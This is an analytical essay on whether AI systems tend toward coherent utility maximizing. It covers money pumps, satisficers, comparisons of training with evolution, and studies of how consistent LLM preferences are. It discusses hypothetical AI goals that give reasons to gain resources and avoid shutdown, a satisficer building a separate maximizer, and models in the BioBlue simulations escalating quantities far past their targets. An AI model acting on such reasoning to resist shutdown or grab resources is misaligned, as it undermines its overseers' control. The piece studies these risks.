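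An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An animal has two minutes to feed. Food A provides 6 units of energy and food B provides 4, and each takes both minutes to eat. Food C provides 3 units and takes one minute. The animal chooses A over B and B over C. But A and C occur together only in rich places, where another item worth 5 units appears after a minute and takes a minute to eat. So when the animal finds A and C together, it eats C and then the new item, for 8 units instead of 6.

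The choices form a cycle if we describe them only by the food the animal picks first, but they are consistent if we describe them by total energy: 6 over 4, 4 over 3 and 8 over 6. The inconsistency returns if the environment changes. If an experimenter offered A and C in a cage where no other food appears, an animal that still followed its old rule would take C and get 3 units instead of 6. Selection has made the animal's choices coherent in its usual surroundings, but they may be wasteful elsewhere.

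An animal's choices can also look inconsistent because its state has changed. In the starling experiments in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, adding an inferior option changed the birds' choices between the other options, but only when their energy state also differed.

These cases weaken the claim that biology has refuted the coherence argument, because some of the best-known violations may disappear when the behavior is described more fully. *Irrational choice and the value of information* defends optimality models on similar grounds, treating failed predictions as a guide to better models. That is reasonable if researchers can check the added details independently, as they can with hunger. Without such checks, they could make any behavior look coherent by choosing a suitable description.

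### Which utility function?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used that fact in 2018 to challenge the third premise, showing that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. These trades can maximize utility if the agent most wants a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, even though they look like a money pump. More generally, we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so that even a creature that just twitches on the ground counts as a perfect maximizer.

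So we cannot tell whether an AI system is dangerous just from knowing that it maximizes *some* utility function. To predict this, we need some idea of which utility functions are likely. Bales's example of a more worrying utility function assigns 1 unit to every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. A system with that goal might have reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down, because both would help it win more games. But this danger comes from the scope of the goal and does not follow from the four axioms.

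In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that an agent can have inconsistent preferences even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior. Grace imagines an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for an evenings-only membership, although the $5 membership did not have that restriction.

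If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. It would have no such reason if it wanted exactly this series of purchases. Grace expects the corrected assistant to want much the same things as before and pursue them with less waste. It is unlikely to start wanting elaborate sequences of purchases. In that sense, greater coherence would usually make an agent more goal-directed.

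This is a good answer to Shah if the agent already has goals. It turns a claim about what must happen into one about what is likely, and Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. The pressure has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. There is also no agreed way to tell which processes inside an AI system count as its preferences, so it may be hard to show that a particular system is inconsistent.

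The reply also does not explain where goals come from. Developers may supply them through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions. Levine notes that even then, the system often does not adopt a high score as its own goal.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Even if training produced a satisficer, the satisficer might later become a maximizer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) considers an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. By definition, a maximizer with the same utility function makes decisions with at least as much expected utility. A satisficer that can rewrite itself could therefore reach its level by becoming a maximizer, which may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

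A commenter gave Armstrong an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips from a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9 but can refuse them and get 10 instead. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. Refusing the 9, as a maximizer would, raises the expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

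The result depends on how Sally makes decisions. If 8.5 were enough for her, she would have no reason to change. If she could commit beforehand to refusing the first prize, she would reach 9 without becoming a maximizer in her other decisions. If she only cared about the chance of getting at least 9 paperclips, that chance would be one half either way.

Armstrong's satisficer also differs from Simon's in that it can calculate expected utilities but doesn't insist on the highest. Simon's can't work out which option is best, so it may not be able to make itself a maximizer. Armstrong's comparison also leaves out the time and effort of making decisions, which can be a reason to stop early.

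Armstrong is therefore right that a satisficer of this kind has no reason to refuse to become a maximizer, but that doesn't mean it will want to. If it already expects to reach its level, it is equally content to stay as it is. It is also content with any other action that reaches the level, including dangerous ones such as building a separate maximizer to do the work. Limiting how much expected utility an agent seeks does not rule out such actions, so its designers would have to prohibit them explicitly, which Armstrong considers very difficult.

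## How gradient training differs from natural selection, and how coherent trained models are

Critics of the coherence argument often point out that natural selection produced people and other capable animals, none of which seems to maximize a single fixed utility function. People's wants depend on the situation and change over their lives. The critics argue that if selection could produce minds capable of science without making them maximizers, AI training need not produce maximizers either.

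One capable non-maximizer is enough to show that human-level ability doesn't require maximizing, but it tells us little about minds more capable than ours. Defenders of the coherence argument reply that selection may not have had time to make humans more coherent, because humans started building AI soon after they became clever enough to build computers. AI systems, they say, might finish the process by rewriting themselves or designing more coherent successors. Critics answer that an agent whose values shift with context has no reason to want fixed ones. That may be true, but such an agent could still build a maximizer to do some job for it. The defenders, however, assume that there is a process to finish, which is what the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

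In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead use evolution to argue that training instills the wrong goals, just as selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception. Their claim is about which goals a system has, not how coherent it is. A model could pursue the wrong goal with perfect coherence, or have cyclic preferences among harmless outcomes.

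### When selection resembles gradient descent

Both uses of evolution depend on how closely training resembles natural selection, and under some conditions the resemblance is close. Suppose mutations raise or lower each trait equally often and by the same small amount. For one trait, a mutation that raises it increases fitness by a proportion *s*, and one that lowers it reduces fitness by *s*. By Kimura's formula, the helpful mutation's chance of spreading through the whole population exceeds the harmful one's by about 2*s*, whatever the population size. If *s* is 1 in 100,000, the difference is about 1 in 50,000 whether the population is 10,000 or 10 million.

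Averaged over many mutations, each trait changes in proportion to how steeply fitness rises with it, just as gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to how steeply the error falls. This match holds only if mutations are small, the environment is constant, and each mutation takes over or disappears before the next arises. The comparison also leaves out sexual reproduction, the splitting of species, and anything an animal learns during its life, so it describes real evolution only loosely.

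Even when the average direction is the same, gradient descent gets much more information from each step than natural selection does. In a network with a billion parameters, the gradient gives the slope of the error for every parameter. A random change of the same size as a gradient step would typically affect the error only about one thirty-thousandth as much, and half the time it would increase the error.

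Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behavior, while selection adjusts a genome, which sets up a brain that then learns for itself. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. When the person dies, what the brain learned is lost, except for what culture passes on.

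Pope uses this difference to argue against expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but it also matters for coherence. Gradient descent can directly change an inconsistent habit of choice if the habit affects the score, whereas evolution could correct one only through genes that affect how a brain learns. Animals' inconsistency is therefore weaker evidence about trained networks than it first appears. Learning within a human lifetime is more like gradient descent. It doesn't seem to turn people into maximizers either, although nobody designed the brain's rewards to make people consistent.

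Training is more like selective breeding than natural selection because AI developers can design the rewards. People who bred dogs from wolves favored animals that behaved well around humans, and dogs adapted to that standard. Developers choose a model's training text and which behavior to reward, so they could reward coherence. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with small models. The researchers asked each model how likely various events were, calculated which action had the highest expected utility given its answers, and trained it to choose that action. The models became substantially more coherent, even in subject areas the training had not covered.

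### Training that settles for a pass

Natural selection doesn't stop at good enough, because fitness is relative, but some AI training does have a threshold. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and a checker gives each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training program then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt, and a negative one makes it less likely.

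If six of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If all eight pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no update, even if the attempts barely passed.

The pressure to improve fades as the model gets better. In groups of eight attempts, a model that passes 75% of the time will pass all eight in about 10% of groups, while one that passes 99% of the time will do so in about 92%. Scoring above the pass mark earns no extra reward, though a comfortable margin may make failure less likely.

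The threshold comes from the developers' choice of score. If they also reward speed, eight passing attempts will usually have different scores, and the faster ones will get positive advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores magnifies small differences. As in biology, a process that stops at a threshold need not produce a satisficer.

### Why minimizing error need not produce a maximizer

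Training programs minimize something, but the models they produce may not minimize anything. For example, a procedure that fits a straight line to house prices searches for the line with the smallest total squared error. The finished line just converts a house's size into a predicted price, without searching for or comparing anything.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Hot Mess of AI*, arguing that we shouldn't expect language models to act as optimizers without considerable effort, because systems that optimize a fixed objective are a tiny share of all possible systems. This argument isn't convincing by itself, because training doesn't pick systems at random. Systems that translate French accurately are also a tiny share, yet training produces them.

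Their experiment is better evidence. They trained networks of several sizes to copy each step of an optimizer that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but the consistent part of their error shrank faster than the random part. The networks seem to have learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably over many steps.

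A model can also be incoherent even if its training succeeds perfectly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) imagines a body of text by two authors, one who accepts a claim and one who rejects it. The first wrote 80% of the formal passages, and the second wrote 80% of the casual ones. The best possible predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 80% when asked formally and 20% when asked casually. Someone could use casual language to buy a bet from it for 20 cents that pays a dollar if the claim is true, then use formal language to sell the bet back for 80 cents, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

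A model that predicts text can give different answers to the same question phrased in different ways, because style is evidence about who is writing. This is a problem when people use the model to answer questions and expect the same answer however they phrase them. More data or a larger model would not help, because the predictions are already as good as they can be.

Dragonevskiy also trained small models against an opponent that looked for profitable bets of this kind. Their contradictions between a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the models ended up giving uninformative answers, which are an easy way to avoid contradiction. Adding a term that rewarded well-calibrated probabilities prevented this.

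### How consistent are models' stated preferences?

*Utility Engineering* provides the best-known evidence that coherence appears without special training. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, repeated the questions with the options swapped, and fitted a utility function to the answers.

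The larger models' preferences were more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. The utility the larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. GPT-4o was less coherent in how it valued money over time. It discounted future money hyperbolically, as people often do. An agent that discounts this way can prefer a larger, later payment to a smaller, earlier one when both are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it is close.

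Averaging over the two orders of presentation also hides some inconsistency. A model that always picked whichever option came first would look indifferent between the two. The test also provides little evidence about completeness. *Utility Engineering* treats more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, while *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scores completeness by how often the answer is one of the options offered. Neither measure distinguishes indifference from the gaps that Thornley described, where an agent still has no preference between two options after one improves slightly.

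Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, if a model prefers a fairly effective malaria drug to a new park, it should also prefer a very effective drug. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checking the results, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They compared every step with 30 other outcomes, asking the model each question 20 times. A ladder passed a comparison if the model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. The table shows the share of comparisons that passed.

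| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models did better when allowed to reason before answering, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. A model would fail the test if it chose one version 10 times out of 20 and the next, stronger version 9 times, so some failures may be trivial. A model that ignored the improvements entirely would still pass.

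Wording and context can matter even more. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose one option 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under another that was logically equivalent. Not every change has so large an effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested which of two countries Llama 3.3 70B preferred and found that paraphrasing the question made much less difference than asking for the answer as a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards in eight scenarios. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others barely changed.

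Dragonevskiy suggests one explanation. A model that has learned to imitate many writers may express different preferences in different kinds of writing. Each set of preferences could be fairly coherent, even if the model as a whole is not.

Models' moral choices are also only partly coherent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. A single ranking of moral principles fitted a model's choices in 36 of the 60 cases, but the models applied such a ranking decisively, choosing the same way at least 90% of the time, in only 8 cases. GPT-5.2 was the only model that did well on this stricter test.

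*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a direct test of the four axioms of expected utility. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that the models violated them widely but did substantially better when they used more reasoning. Andrews also describes working money pumps that Chadwick and colleagues built against language models, so the losses in the coherence argument can happen in practice.

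In familiar kinds of choice, however, models can be very consistent. Andrews cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided a budget between two goods at various prices. Its choices came closer to maximizing a utility function than those of people in similar experiments. The researchers could remove the inconsistencies by reducing its budgets in their analysis by less than 0.3% on average. But with only two goods and a limited number of budgets, the model had few opportunities to contradict itself.

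An expected-utility maximizer also needs coherent probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probability for an event equals the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely the model thinks each circumstance is. The discrepancies varied about 4.5-fold in size among seven frontier models. Unlike in the tests of preferences, longer reasoning was not associated with smaller discrepancies.

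### Do models act on these preferences?

A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not try to bring about the ones it ranks highest. *Utility Engineering* tests this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utility functions to seven models' choices, and the functions correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes ranked high by the model and sometimes low. Other AI models judged the entries without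 seeing the promises.

Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better entries, since entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to make an effort. The promises did have some effect, since the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor when winning would fund something harmful.

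If a model maximized the fitted utilities, believed the promises and could improve its chances, it should have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked higher. The models may not have believed the promises, or training may have taught them to put the same effort into any harmless task. Either way, the results are a reason not to treat a fitted utility function as a goal that the model pursues.

### Variable errors and runaway behavior

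Hägele and colleagues use the word "incoherence" for something other than broken preference axioms. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

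This score has no fixed relation to the axioms. An agent that followed the same cyclic preferences every time could score 0, while an agent with a single clear goal could score close to 1 if it made careless mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so difficulty does not fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but slightly more incoherent on the hardest, although this increase was noisy.

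These results don't necessarily contradict Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes preferences more consistent. That study compared models with reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues looked at attempts that happened to run long, perhaps because the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all but Sonnet 4.

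Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their tests support this for tasks with a known right answer and a suitable training objective. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers reward the wrong objective, because a more capable model would pursue it more reliably.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports failures that look more like runaway maximizing. The study put two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple simulations and ran each model ten times for 100 steps. In one simulation, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, much as an animal keeps its body temperature steady. Each step, the model chose how much to add, and the quantity also changed at random, falling by 1 on average. The model gained 1 point for each unit it added. If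 the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit between the quantity and the target. At 11 units too high, it therefore lost 110 points, far more than it could gain by adding a few more units.

The models often did well for tens of steps and then failed. In some runs they kept pushing a quantity far past its target, sometimes by increasing amounts. In simulations with two goals, they sometimes pursued one and neglected the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures systematically resemble the behavior of runaway optimizers.

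But the models were not maximizing their rewards, because they lost points for overshooting the target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the escalation may have come from models copying patterns in their own earlier actions, which remained in the prompt. They identified the failures partly by reading the logs, and they tested only two models, both now old. The experiment shows that a model can keep increasing one quantity without being an expected-utility maximizer, and that telling it to keep that quantity within bounds may not be enough to stop it.
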